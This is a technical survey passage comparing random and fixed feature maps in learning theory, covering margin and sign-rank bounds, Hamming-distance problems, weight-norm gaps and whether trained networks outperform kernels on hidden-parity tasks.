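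The identity map has n features and makes no errors. A margin of 1/3 corresponds to R = 3, so 432 features are enough for an average error of 1% for any n, by the random projection bound. Chornomaz and colleagues applied the bound to this class.

No single draw of the projection is good for every function. If n is larger than 432, a matrix that takes n dimensions to 432 sends some unit vector x to zero. The function with w = x labels x as +1 and −x as −1, but both have the same features. If D puts probability ½ on each, every predictor that uses these features errs at least half the time. Different draws send different vectors to zero.

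The same is true of every continuous map. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from the unit sphere in n dimensions to fewer than n features gives some pair x and −x the same features. A fixed map with fewer than n features and an error below one half must therefore be discontinuous, so some inputs very close to each other get quite different features.

Chornomaz and colleagues also proved a bound for fixed maps that jump. Suppose a fixed map with d features has an error below 1/(d + 1) for every function and distribution. Take any d + 1 inputs on which the function is defined and make them equally likely. An error below 1/(d + 1) means no errors on these inputs, so some weight vector gets all of them right. Each labelled input restricts the weights to a convex set. By Helly's theorem, if every d + 1 of a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then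 all of them do. So for every finite set of labelled inputs, some weight vector gets all of them right, and the map is in effect exact. But an exact map for this class needs n features, so if d is less than n, the error must be at least 1/(d + 1) for some function and distribution. When n is large, an error of 1% therefore requires at least 99 features.

That bound does not grow with n, and at an error of one third it requires only two features. Chornomaz and colleagues conjectured that the true number grows without limit. Bindua and colleagues proved this in May 2026. For every fixed margin and every fixed error below one half, a fixed map needs at least a constant times

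√(n/log n)

features. So there is no bound on how many times more features a fixed map may need than a random one. One can also put the classes for all n together into a single class, in which each function is defined on inputs of only one dimension. A random map with 432 features then has an average error of at most 1%, while no fixed map with finitely many features gets its error down to 49%.

The constant depends on the margin and the error, and Bindua and colleagues don't compute it. If it were 1, √(n/log n) would exceed 432 only above about 2.8 million dimensions. In moderate dimensions, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the random map.

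### Why few features force large blocks of equal labels

The proof uses a table with a row for each function and a column for each input. A monochromatic rectangle is a set of rows and a set of columns whose defined labels are all the same where they cross. The proof shows that if a class has a good fixed map with few features, its table has a large monochromatic rectangle, and that the half-space table has no large one.

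For maps without errors, Noga Alon, János Pach and colleagues had already proved the first part in 2005. Their idea is easiest to see in the plane, where each input is a point and each function is a line separating the +1s from the −1s. Two crossing lines can divide any set of points into four roughly equal quarters. Any other line crosses each of them at most once, so it misses at least one quarter, and all the points there have the same label. With four quarters and two labels, at least an eighth of the functions miss the same quarter and give it the same label. In a table of 1,000 functions and 1,000 inputs, this yields a single-label rectangle of about 125 functions by 250 inputs. In d dimensions, a theorem of Andrew and Frances Yao gives 2ᵈ parts instead of four, and the rectangle shrinks accordingly.

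This argument fails if the fixed map may make errors. Each function then corresponds to a random hyperplane that classifies each input correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. Inputs in the same part can have different labels even if the hyperplane does not cross that part, because it may misclassify some of them.

Bindua and colleagues get around this by tracking a number β such that, for every function and every pair of inputs with opposite labels, the random hyperplane gets both labels right with probability at least β. At the start, β is at least 1 − 2ε. They also prove a new geometric theorem, that any large set of points in general position in d dimensions contains d groups, each with at least a d^(−O(d)) fraction of the points, such that every hyperplane through the origin misses at least one group. The proof then splits into two cases.

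- For at least half of the functions, some group has only one label. Then at least one function in 4d shares the same group and the same label, and these functions form a monochromatic rectangle with that group.
- For at least half of the functions, every group contains both labels. For each such function, its random hyperplane misses some group with probability at least 1/d. A hyperplane that misses a group cannot separate any two inputs in it. The proof keeps only the inputs in that group and discards the hyperplanes that miss it. Among those that remain, the probability of getting a pair right is higher by a factor of at least d/(d − 1).

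The second case cannot go on for ever because β is a probability. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, β starts at 0.8 and can rise to 0.889 and then 0.988. A third increase would take it above 1, so the first case must occur by then. In general there are at most about d·log(1/(1 − 2ε)) increases. Each one reduces the number of functions by a factor of at most 2d and the number of inputs by a factor of d^(O(d)). For a table with M functions and N inputs, the final rectangle therefore has at least

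d^(−Cd) · M functions and d^(−Cd²) · N inputs,

where C depends only on ε. With the Yao–Yao partition there would be up to about 2ᵈ increases, and the rectangle would be far too small to be useful.

The groups come from d input points whose directions are well spread out, each with many other inputs very close by. A hyperplane that cut through all d groups would have to be almost parallel to all d directions, which is impossible because the directions span the space so well.

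The second half of the proof uses a 1987 theorem by Péter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl. Take the version of the class in which both inputs and functions are strings of n values ±1, and the label is the sign of ⟨x, y⟩ if |⟨x, y⟩| exceeds γn. The table has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, or 4ⁿ entries. Frankl and Rödl showed that any rectangle with more than (4 − c)ⁿ entries, for some c > 0 that depends on γ, contains both labels. Combining this with the rectangle above gives

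d^(C(d + d²)) ≥ (4/(4 − c))ⁿ.

Taking logarithms shows that d²·log d is at least a constant times n, which gives the √(n/log n) bound. Dividing the strings by √n turns them into unit vectors, so the bound also holds on the sphere.

The square root comes from the d² in the number of inputs. If the rectangle lost only a factor of d^(O(d)) inputs in total, the same calculation would give n/log n, close to the n features of the identity map. Bindua and colleagues leave open where the true number lies between √(n/log n) and n.

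### The role of the missing labels

Most of this table is blank. For strings of 100 values and γ = 1/3, only about 0.09% of the pairs have a label. The blanks make the class easier for a random projection, which doesn't have to get close cases right. They help any fixed map in the same way, so the comparison is fair. But it covers only partial classes, so the next question is whether filling in the blanks would give an ordinary class with the same gap.

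No way of filling in the undefined entries keeps the margin. In communication complexity, this table is known as the Gap Hamming Distance problem, where two parties must decide whether their strings are nearly equal or nearly opposite. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) proves that for every completion of this family of tables, the number of bits the parties must exchange grows without limit, even with shared random bits. A family of tables has a fixed margin only if that number stays bounded. Every completed version of the class therefore needs weights whose norm grows with n, and a constant number of features is no longer enough for the random projection.

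An ordinary class that does have a fixed margin might not show the gap either. *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant* (2025) leaves open whether every family of complete tables with a fixed margin also has constant sign-rank. Its main theorem rules out one candidate counterexample by showing that tables that compare a fixed k with the number of positions in which two strings differ have constant sign-rank, however long the strings are. If every such family does have constant sign-rank, then a fixed map with a bounded number of features can match the random projection on any of them, and even make no errors. A gap for ordinary classes would then have to come from a class without a fixed margin, and by the copying argument it could not exceed the logarithmic factor.

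## Can a random feature map be replaced by a fixed one that makes no errors?

On a finite set of inputs, joining copies of a random map gives a fixed map with small errors and adds only a moderate number of features. A fixed map without errors can need far more. Kamath and colleagues gave a class for which the size of a random map is polynomial in the input length n, while every fixed map without errors needs exponentially many features.

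### A list of equality tests

Each function in the class has its own n-bit string h. It splits both h and the n-bit input x into k blocks of p bits and compares them block by block. It returns −1 if the last matching block is odd-numbered, and +1 otherwise. For example, if h = 01 10 11 and x = 01 10 00, blocks 1 and 2 match. The last match is even-numbered, so the function returns +1.

Write [xᵢ = hᵢ] for the test that equals 1 if block i matches and 0 if it does not. The score

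1 − 2·[x₁ = h₁] + 4·[x₂ = h₂] − 8·[x₃ = h₃] + …

always has the right sign, because the weight of each block is larger than all the earlier weights combined. In the example, the score is 1 − 2 + 4 = 3.

This gives an exact fixed map with 2ᵖ features per block, one for each possible content, plus a constant. For the target h, the learner puts the weight ±2ⁱ on the feature for content hᵢ in block i.

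A random map can use far fewer features by hashing. For each block, it randomly assigns every possible content to one of B buckets. It has one feature for each combination of block and bucket. The learner tests whether xᵢ and hᵢ fall into the same bucket. Two different contents share a bucket with probability 1/B, so the score is wrong on any given input with probability at most k/B. Setting B = k/ε makes this probability at most ε and gives the map k²/ε + 1 features.

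Kamath and colleagues take p = k^(1/3) + log₂k, so the exact map above has about k²·2^(k^(1/3)) features. Arkadev Chattopadhyay and Nikhil Mande proved in 2018 that every exact map needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) features, for some constant c > 0. Since n^(1/4) is roughly k^(1/3), the number of features in the map above is optimal up to the constant in the exponent.

The buckets do not need to be random. Each block can be read as the coefficients of a polynomial over a finite field with q elements, and the r-th hash function evaluates that polynomial at the point r. Two different polynomials with t coefficients agree at no more than t − 1 points, so at most t − 1 of the q hash functions put two given blocks in the same bucket. A fixed map can contain the features for all q points, kq² in total. For any x, at most a fraction k(t − 1)/q of the points give a false match. Under any input distribution,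 some point therefore has an error no larger than this fraction, and the learner puts all its weight on the features for that point. A q of about n/ε is enough, so the number of features is polynomial.

The table gives the sizes of these maps.

| Blocks k | Input bits n | Random, error 1% | Fixed, error 1% | Fixed, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 64,000 | 3.6 million | 4 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10²¹ |
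| 1,000,000 | 120 million | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²³ | 10⁴² |

(In the first row, the exact map is smaller than the polynomial construction, so it appears in both columns.) Forbidding errors causes the exponential growth, which occurs only in the last column. Randomness reduces the size by at most a further polynomial factor.

### The general argument behind the upper bound

Kamath and colleagues prove their upper bound using a result of Alman and Williams. It states that if a depth-2 threshold circuit with s gates computes h(x) from the N bits that describe h and x, then the circuit gives a random map with on the order of s²N²/ε features.

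Hashing explains this formula too. Each gate in the first layer compares a number that depends on h with a number that depends on x. Only the order of these numbers matters, so we can replace them by their ranks, which have at most N bits. A number a is larger than b if, at some position, a has a 1, b has a 0, and all earlier bits agree. At most one position can satisfy this, so the gate's output is a sum of N equality tests. The whole circuit uses sN tests. If each test uses sN/ε buckets, the chance of any false match is at most ε, and there are s²N²/ε features in total.

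In the block class, an equality test is the sum of two comparisons minus 1, since a = b exactly when a ≥ b and a ≤ b. The circuit therefore has O(k) gates, which is at most O(n), and N = 2n. This gives the O(n⁴/ε) features that Kamath and colleagues state. The direct hashing map is smaller because it tests equality without splitting the numbers into bits.

Both maps need huge weights. In the block class, the largest weight is 2ᵏ times the smallest, which for 1,000 blocks is about 10³⁰¹, far beyond the range of single-precision floating-point numbers. Kamath and colleagues point out this limitation and ask whether a similar gap exists for the weight norm.

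### Why exact maps need so many features

Proofs that exact maps must be large often use a method that Forster introduced in 2002. The method scales the feature vectors and weight vectors to length 1, so that the size of an output is the distance between an input's feature vector and the separating plane. For any fixed distribution of inputs, if an exact map with d features exists, then some exact choice of feature and weight vectors, possibly different from the original one, makes this distance at least about 1/d on average for every function. To rule out small maps, it is therefore enough to show that every exact choice of vectors makes the average distance extremely small for some function.

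Bun and Juvekar used this method in October 2026 for intersections of two half-spaces. Each function in their class is given by two integer vectors, a₁ and a₂, and each input consists of two more, b₁ and b₂. All four vectors have d coordinates, which can be as large as 2^(Cd) for a constant C. The label is −1 if a₁·b₁ ≤ 0 and a₂·b₂ ≤ 0, and +1 otherwise.

A fixed map with 2d + 1 features, the coordinates of b₁ and b₂ and a constant, has an error of at most one third under every input distribution. The learner has three candidate predictors: the first half-space, the second half-space and the constant +1. If the label is −1, both half-spaces are right. If it is +1, the constant is right and so is at least one half-space. On every input, at least two of the three predictors are right, so under any distribution one of them is right with probability at least two thirds.

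To prove the lower bound, we replace the integer vectors with unit vectors and suppose that an exact arrangement exists. Averaging its output over all pairs of functions and inputs with given inner products s₁ = a₁·b₁ and s₂ = a₂·b₂ gives a smooth function H(s₁, s₂). This function must be negative when both arguments are negative and positive in the other three quadrants. Near the origin, a polynomial of moderate degree approximates H very closely.

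But no polynomial has these signs near the origin, where its terms of lowest degree dominate. If that degree is even, these terms take the same value at (s₁, s₂) and (−s₁, −s₂), but the polynomial must have opposite signs in the quadrant where both coordinates are positive and the one where both are negative. If the degree is odd, their value changes sign between these points, but the polynomial must be positive in both remaining quadrants. The polynomial must therefore vanish, and H must be exponentially small. Random unit vectors in high dimension almost always have inner products near zero, so the average distance to the plane is also exponentially small, and Forster's method gives a lower bound of 2^(Ω(d)) features. Most of the extra work in the proof is in rounding the unit vectors to integers.

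This bound has the right order, since Bun and Juvekar also give an exact map with 2^(O(d)) features. The best earlier gap of this kind was smaller. Chornomaz and colleagues had shown that majority votes of three half-spaces need d^(Ω(log d)) features without errors but only d with an error of one third. (Bun and Juvekar got a first version of their proof by prompting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and then simplified and strengthened it.)

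The small map in this example is fixed, so randomness doesn't cause the gap. However, the argument with three predictors only works for an error of one third, and doesn't show that a small map can reach an error of, say, 1%.

### When the learner knows the input distribution

Kamath and colleagues' second gap is larger, but they prove it under the assumption that the learner knows the input distribution. It concerns classes of VC dimension 2, such as the intervals on a line. Intervals have VC dimension 2 because an interval can contain either, both or neither of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

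When the input distribution is known, a short list of functions is enough to approximate every function in such a class. For example, if the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, rounding both ends of an interval to the nearest multiple of 0.1 changes the label of at most 10% of the inputs. There are only 56 rounded intervals, including the empty one. With one feature for each, the learner can reach an error of at most 10% on any interval by putting all the weight on its rounded version.

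Haussler's theorem extends this to every class of small VC dimension V. A slightly weaker version has a short proof.

1. Add functions from the class to a list as long as each new one disagrees with every function already on it with probability more than ε. When no further function qualifies, every function in the class is within ε of one on the list.
2. Let L be the length of the list, and draw m = 2·ln(L)/ε random inputs. Two functions on the list agree on all of them with probability at most 1/L². There are fewer than L²/2 pairs, so for some draw all L functions give different labellings.
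3. A class of VC dimension V can label m inputs in at most (em/V)^V ways. Therefore L ≤ (2e·ln(L)/(εV))^V.

For V = 2 and ε = 0.1, this gives fewer than 100,000 representatives, however many inputs and functions there are. Haussler's version removes the logarithm, so the number of features is of order 1/ε² for V = 2. The outputs of this map are exactly ±1, so the squared and hinge losses are at most 2ε. When the feature vectors are shrunk to length 1, the weight norm is √L, which is also bounded.

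In contrast, Noga Alon, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff had shown in 2016 that some classes of VC dimension 2 on n-bit inputs need 2^(Ω(n)) features if no errors are allowed. One example uses the points and lines of a plane over a finite field with q elements. The plane has N = q² points, each line contains q of them, and two lines share at most one point. The class has one function for each of N lines, with arbitrary labels on the points of its line and −1 everywhere else. To give three points all eight combinations of labels, the class would need two different functions that are both +1 on the same two points. This is impossible because their lines share at most one point, so the VC dimension is at most 2.

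There are 2^(qN) ways to choose the labels on the lines, while d features can produce at most (8eN/d)^(2dN) tables of N functions on N inputs. For most choices of labels, d must therefore be at least about √N/(2·log₂(8eN/d)). For 100-bit inputs, this bound is about 9 × 10¹² features.

If the learner knows that the inputs are uniformly distributed, one constant feature is enough, because each function is −1 on all but a fraction 1/q of the points. If the inputs all lie on one line, two features are enough, because every other function is −1 on all but one of that line's points.

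The same counting argument applies if a single random map has to work for every distribution, because for any function the inputs can be distributed uniformly on its line. If the average error is at most 10% for every function, some draw of the map gets at least 90% of all the labels on the lines right. Allowing these errors multiplies the number of tables that the map covers by 2^(0.47qN), which is far too small a factor to make up the difference. The random map still needs about 5 × 10¹² features on 100-bit inputs.

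For this class, then, nearly all of the gap comes from knowing the distribution. The argument also answers one of the questions that Kamath and colleagues left open, by showing that the number of features a random map needs in the distribution-free setting cannot be bounded by a function of the VC dimension alone.

### Serving most functions instead of all

Karchmer and Malach look for an unbounded gap between random and exact feature maps in the distribution-free setting. They use their own measure, average probabilistic dimension complexity, which lets the random map depend on a prior over the functions and fail on a small share δ of them. If ε and δ are constants, one of their theorems bounds the number of features by a constant times the SQ dimension (the number of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class) to the power 24.01. For a class built from Zarankiewicz matrices, they state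 that O(1/ε) features are enough for most functions, while exact maps need 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))).

As stated, the theorem is false for the class of points and lines. Nearly uncorrelated functions disagree on almost half of the inputs, and by step 3 above, a class of VC dimension 2 contains only a bounded number of functions that all disagree this much with each other. The SQ dimension is therefore at most a constant, so the theorem would give a constant number of features. But by the counting argument, the map needs about √N/log N features even if it may fail on a share δ of the functions, because this only raises the average error from ε to ε + δ.

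The problem is the order in which the proof chooses the function and the input distribution. It relies on a result by Sherstov about functions and inputs drawn independently of each other, so it doesn't cover an opponent who chooses the distribution to suit a particular function, as in the points-and-lines example. The proof supports only a result for a known distribution, where Kamath and colleagues had already found an unbounded gap.

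Finding a random map that works for most functions would not be much easier than finding one that works for all of them. Suppose that for every prior over the functions, some random map with d features has an average error of at most ε, under every input distribution, on all but a share δ of the functions, measured by that prior. For finite classes, von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives a single random map with d features whose average error is at most ε + δ for every function and every input distribution.

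### The gap in weight norm

In November, Wunderlich (2026), in *A note on a problem in communication complexity*, answered Kamath and colleagues' question about the weight norm using a function that Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov had studied in 2010. The function's inputs, h and x, each consist of m groups of m² bits. Its output is yes if every group has at least one position where both strings have a 1.

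Razborov and Sherstov proved that an exact map needs 2^(Ω(m)) features for this class. By the random projection bound, an exact map with weight norm R yields one with on the order of R²·m³ features, so R must also be at least 2^(Ω(m)).

A random map can use much shorter weights. Wunderlich derives this from a general theorem about random polynomials, but a direct construction shows the idea. For one group, draw T random sets of positions with different densities, and let cᵣ be the number of common 1s in the r-th set. The polynomial

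P = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) ⋯ (1 − c_T)

is 0 if the group has no common 1, and it is 1 if at least one set contains exactly one. A set of suitable density does so with a constant probability. With T of order log m · log(m/ε), all m groups come out right with probability at least 1 − ε. The score P₁ + … + P_m − m + ½ is then positive exactly when the answer is yes.

Multiplying out the score gives a sum of terms. Each term is the product of a coefficient, a function of h and a function of x, where both functions take only the values 0 and 1. The weight norm is at most a constant times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For fixed ε, that sum is at most m^(O(log²m)), which grows faster than any fixed power of m but far more slowly than 2^(Ω(m)).

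Randomness isn't essential here either. If we join K copies of this map and give all the weight to the best one for a given function and input distribution, the weight norm grows by a factor of √K. With K of order m³, the fixed map's error is slightly larger than the random map's, and the weight norm is still at most m^(O(log²m)). The gap is specific to the margin loss, because the polynomial's wrong outputs can be enormous and make the average hinge loss large.

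For finite classes, this gap in weight norm is bounded. Suppose a random map has norm R and a small average margin error for every function and distribution.

1. By the minimax theorem, we can choose random weights that make the output right, with a margin, on every single input with high probability.
2. Draw T random directions g, and take a majority vote of the products sign(g·w) · sign(g·φ(x)). Each product has the same sign as the output with probability ½ plus something of order 1/R, so T of order R² makes the vote reliable.
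3. The vote is a function of T signs. Written as a sum of products of signs, it has coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 2^(T/2).
4. Average the votes over all draws. The result has the right sign on every input and stays a fixed distance away from zero.

This average is a linear predictor on a fixed, exact feature map, and its weight norm is at most 2^(O(R²)). If the weight norm needed with the random map stays bounded as the class grows, so does the norm needed with the best exact map.

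### Unbounded gaps for ordinary classes

A fixed map that makes no errors can need far more features than a random one. This happens under the squared loss for classes in which each function marks one input. An exact map needs one feature per input, while the number of features a random projection needs to reach a given average loss does not depend on the number of inputs. The gap therefore grows without bound as the number of inputs grows.

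Chornomaz and colleagues found an unbounded gap under the 0/1 loss for half-spaces with a fixed margin. Their result relies on functions that are undefined on inputs too close to the boundary, so it leaves open whether the gap can also be unbounded for an ordinary class, whose functions label every input.

Every class with a bounded weight norm, and so a fixed margin, has a random map with a bounded number of features. An ordinary family with bounded norm and growing sign-rank would therefore show that a random map cannot always be replaced by an error-free fixed map with a bounded number of features. Nati Linial and colleagues asked in 2007 whether such families exist.

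The favourite candidate was the problem of deciding whether two n-bit strings differ in exactly k positions. For k = 1, a random map can assign the n positions at random to 300 buckets and keep the parity of each bucket. Strings that differ in one position then differ in exactly one bucket, while any other pair does so with probability at most 1%. If one string is fixed, the number of differing buckets is a linear function of the other string's 300 parities, so products of at most two parities, 45,151 features in all, are enough to test whether that number is 1. The number of features and the weight norm do not depend on n.

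Several researchers conjectured that the number of features needed for a map with no errors must grow with n. *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant* disproved this in August 2025. The case k = 1 has a short proof.

1. Give each position an arrow of length 1 in the plane, pointing in a generic direction, and send each string to the sum of the arrows at the positions where it has a 1. Strings that differ in one position land exactly 1 apart, and no other pair does.
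2. If a and b are the two points in the plane, the quantity |a − b|² − 1 is zero exactly when the strings differ in one position. It is an inner product of two vectors with four entries each, namely (|a|² − 1, 1, a₁, a₂) and (1, |b|², −2b₁, −2b₂).
3. Its square is an inner product of vectors with ten entries. Subtracting the square from a tiny positive constant gives a number that is positive exactly when the strings differ in one position.

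So 11 features are enough for every n, with no errors, compared with 45,151 for the random map above. However, the margin shrinks as n grows, because the constant must be smaller than the smallest nonzero square.

For larger k, the proof again uses support-rank, the smallest rank of a matrix that is zero in exactly the prescribed places. If q yes-or-no tests determine each label, and the matrix of each test has support-rank at most r, then the whole table has sign-rank at most (1 + r²)^q. For exactly k differences, the final bound is 2^(O(k)) features for every n. The method also covers every problem that can be built from this one by combining a constant number of tests, and some others. According to *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant*, the only remaining candidates known at the time came from a 2024 paper by Sherstov and Andrey Storozhenko.

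Even if a fixed margin always forces a constant sign-rank, intersections of two half-spaces could still give an unbounded gap. In dimension d = 3, for example, the fixed map with 2d + 1 = 7 features has an error of at most one third for every size M of the integer coordinates. Bun and Juvekar construct an exact map whose number of features grows like a power of log M, and they list as open whether a bounded number would be enough. Proving that no bounded number is enough needs a new method, because the average distance that Forster's method relies on never falls below a limit that depends only on d.

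## Can a trained network learn what no random feature map can?

The learner chooses every feature map discussed so far, whether fixed or random, before seeing any labels. Training all the weights of a network lets the features depend on the labels, because gradient descent uses the labels to update the hidden units. For a known input distribution and the squared loss, trained networks provably learn some classes that no kernel of reasonable size can learn. It is an open question whether trained networks have a comparable advantage over random feature maps when the learner must succeed under every input distribution.

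### Finding a hidden parity

*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) studies a parity, where the label is the product of k relevant bits out of n, each +1 or −1. A fraction 1 − α of the inputs is uniformly random. In the rest, each bit is independently +1 with probability 3/4, so its mean is 1/2.

On uniform inputs, no single bit is correlated with the label if k is at least 2. On biased inputs, multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, whose average is 2^(−(k−1)). Multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits, whose average is 2^(−(k+1)). The label's correlation with a relevant bit is therefore four times its correlation with an irrelevant one, although both are small.

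Malach and colleagues build a network that solves the problem in one gradient step. It has about log n layers of smooth units, and its only trainable weights are θ₁, …, θₙ, one per input bit, which all start at zero. When the weights are near zero, the output is approximately 2(θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ). Once some weights reach 3/n while the others are still no larger than 2/n, the output is the product of the bits whose weights reached 3/n.

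1. At the start the output is zero, so the gradient of the squared loss for θᵢ is −2 times the correlation of xᵢ with the label. That is −4α/2ᵏ for a relevant bit and −α/2ᵏ for an irrelevant one.
2. With step size 2ᵏ/(αn), the relevant weights move to 4/n and the others to 1/n.
3. An error of up to α/2ᵏ in the gradient shifts each weight by at most 1/n. The relevant weights still end up between 3/n and 5/n, and the others between 0 and 2/n.
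4. The output is now the parity of the relevant bits, with zero loss.

The learner estimates the gradient from examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, 8·ln(2n/0.01)·(2ᵏ/α)² examples give the required precision with probability 99%.

For kernels, the counting argument for parities applies to the uniform share of the inputs. With p features, the squared loss on some parity is at least

½ − α/2 − p/(2 × number of possible parities).

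The number of examples must be at least the number of features needed, by the representer theorem argument. The table uses α = 0.1.

| Bits n | Relevant bits k | Possible parities | Examples enough for the network | Examples any kernel needs for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7 | 9.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10²³ |

If k = log₂ n, the network needs a number of examples polynomial in n, while kernels need a number that grows faster than any power of n. This holds even if the learner chooses the kernel with full knowledge of the input distribution. The network still uses more examples than necessary. For 128 bits, 45 examples are enough to identify the right parity with probability 99%, if the learner can search through all the candidates.

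The network's tangent kernel at initialization is 4⟨x, x'⟩, which allows only linear predictors. For n = 128, the best linear predictor has a loss of about 0.499992, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0. The gradient step uses the same weak signal that gives this predictor its small advantage to select which bits to multiply.

This network is tailored to the task, since its fixed part already multiplies the selected bits. Malach and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units on the 128-bit problem. It learned the parity when some of the inputs were biased. At the largest share of biased inputs they tried, α = 0.2, no kernel with as many features as this network's NTK can get the loss much below 0.4.

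The tailored network also has an advantage under the 0/1 loss on the class of functions that each return one of n input bits, with uniform inputs. Only the returned bit is correlated with the label. With step size 2/n, its weight moves to exactly 4/n, and every other weight stays within 2/n of zero if the estimated correlation of its bit is at most ½. For a million bits, 153 examples are enough to keep all the other weights within that range with probability 99%, and the network then makes no errors. A lower bound by Kamath and colleagues shows that every kernel needs about 21,000 examples to reach an error of 10%.

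Once the network has found the relevant bits, it computes their parity correctly on every input, including uniform inputs, even though gradient descent could not have learned the parity from them. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (2026) builds on this possibility, arguing that computation, rather than a shortage of data, is the main obstacle in deep learning, and that training on a suitably different distribution can make learning tractable even with SGD.

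Earlier separations between networks and kernels were less extreme. In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2019), for example, the kernel does much better than guessing, and according to Malach and colleagues, the network fairly explicitly amplifies what a kernel can already learn. Malach and colleagues therefore asked whether gradient descent can succeed when the kernel has no advantage over guessing.

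### When the tangent kernel must have an edge

Call the amount by which a predictor's squared loss is below 0.5 its edge. Malach and colleagues show that the tangent kernel must have some edge if gradient descent succeeds from a start where the network outputs 0 on every input. (A designer can arrange this by pairing units that cancel each other out at first.)

Suppose that the gradient estimates are within a distance τ of the true gradient, and that gradient descent reaches a loss below 0.5 whatever the errors within this limit are. Let C² be an upper bound on the squared length of the gradient of the network's output plus the squared output. Then the tangent kernel at the start has an edge of at least

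τ²/(2C²).

The true gradient at the start has length at least τ, because otherwise zero would be a valid estimate at every step and the weights would never move. The linearised model has the same gradient at the start, so moving its weights a distance s against that gradient lowers its loss by at least sτ − s²C²/2. Setting s = τ/C² gives the bound.

Estimating a gradient from m examples gives a τ of about C/√m, so the guaranteed edge is roughly 1/(2m), or 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a million examples per step. The theorem holds for each input distribution and target separately, which explains why the hidden parity needs biased inputs. On uniform inputs, the edge of a tangent kernel with polynomially many features is exponentially small for most parities, so gradient descent starting from a network that outputs zero needs exponentially precise gradients.

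The theorem assumes that training succeeds for all gradient errors of size up to τ, so it does not cover a learner whose random errors happen to help.

### When the inputs give the parity away

A network that starts with a nonzero output can learn even if its tangent kernel has no edge. Malach and colleagues prove this with parities of any two or more bits. With probability 1 − α, the input is uniform and the label is the parity of the relevant bits. With probability α, the input is one particular string, which has +1 at the relevant bits and −1 at the others, and the label is a coin flip. The label is uncorrelated with each individual bit, but a learner can identify the relevant bits from the inputs alone, because relevant bits average α and the others average −α.

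Their network is similar to the previous one, except that its output starts at −1 for every input. The gradient of the squared loss for each weight is the average of (output − label) times that weight's feature. The labels contribute nothing to this average because they are uncorrelated with the features, so the gradient would be zero if the output started at zero. With an output of −1, the gradient is minus the average of the feature, which differs between relevant and irrelevant bits. The features are the bits plus a constant, 5α/3, so their averages are 8α/3 and 2α/3. One step again separates the two groups, and the trained network has a loss of α, all of it on the inputs with random labels.

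The tangent kernel at the start of training has only constant and linear features, and its edge is exactly zero. Any other kernel that the learner chooses without knowing the input distribution has an exponentially small edge on some parity, unless it has exponentially many features.

A learner who knows the input distribution can do better. For the squared loss, Malach and colleagues construct a set of T + 1 weight settings by running T steps of gradient descent on the same inputs with every label replaced by 0. The weights therefore depend on the inputs but not on the labels.

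- At some point on the path, the real labels would change the gradient by at least τ. The tangent kernel at that point then has an edge of at least τ²/(2C²), by the same argument as before.
- The labels never change the gradient that much. Gradient descent may then follow the path to its end, so the function there must have whatever edge γ the training guarantees. The tangent kernel at the end includes that function as a feature.

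A tangent kernel drawn at random from the path therefore has an average edge of at least min(γ, τ²/(2C²))/(T + 1). The published statement divides only γ by T + 1, but the argument holds only if both terms are divided. The table gives the guaranteed edge.

| Kernel chosen | Network starts at output 0 | Network starts at another output |
|---|---|---|
| Without knowing the input distribution | τ²/(2C²) | none, can be exponentially small |
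| Knowing the input distribution | τ²/(2C²) | min(γ, τ²/(2C²))/(T + 1) |

### Learning under every input distribution

The biased inputs and the leaked parity both help gradient descent, but a network that must learn a class under every input distribution cannot rely on such help. Karchmer and Malach argue that random features are nearly as powerful as the network in that case.

The main theorem is about mini-batch gradient descent with T steps on a model with p parameters. Each step clips every entry of the gradients of b examples to between −1 and 1, averages the gradients, and rounds the result to multiples of a precision c. The theorem assumes that this training reaches an expected squared loss of at most 1/10 for every function in the class and every input distribution. Then, for any prior over the functions, a random map with a number of features polynomial in Tp/c² has a small average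 0/1 error on most functions, under every input distribution.

**From gradients to statistical queries.** A statistical query (SQ) asks for the average of some function of an example and its label, and the answer may be off by a tolerance τ. Each gradient step needs p such averages, one per parameter. If the batch is large enough for the rounding to hide the sampling error, Tp queries with tolerance c/8 can replace the whole training run of T steps. A theorem by Blum and colleagues then limits the SQ dimension of any class that can be learned with that many queries at that tolerance to about 128·Tp/c².

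**A small SQ dimension gives weak random features.** Among any d + 1 functions from a class of SQ dimension d, at least two must be noticeably correlated. Two functions drawn at random from the prior therefore have some chance of being correlated, so a random function from the class is a weakly predictive feature for the target. Karchmer and Malach use communication complexity to show that, with probability at least of order d⁻⁸, its advantage over guessing is at least of order d⁻⁸.

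**From weak features to an accurate predictor.** Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost repeatedly increase the weight on inputs that the current predictor gets wrong, then add a weak feature that does better on those inputs. The final predictor is a weighted vote of the chosen random features, so it is linear in them.

This gives the bound of order d^24.01 from the previous section. For T = 1,000, p = 10,000 and c = 0.1, the bound is more than 10²⁶⁶, so the theorem only separates polynomial from exponential growth.

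The class built from points and lines in the previous section is a counterexample to the bound in terms of d. The proof of that bound fails at the boosting step. Boosting reweights the inputs according to the mistakes made on a particular target, but the weak correlations hold only for an input distribution chosen independently of the target.

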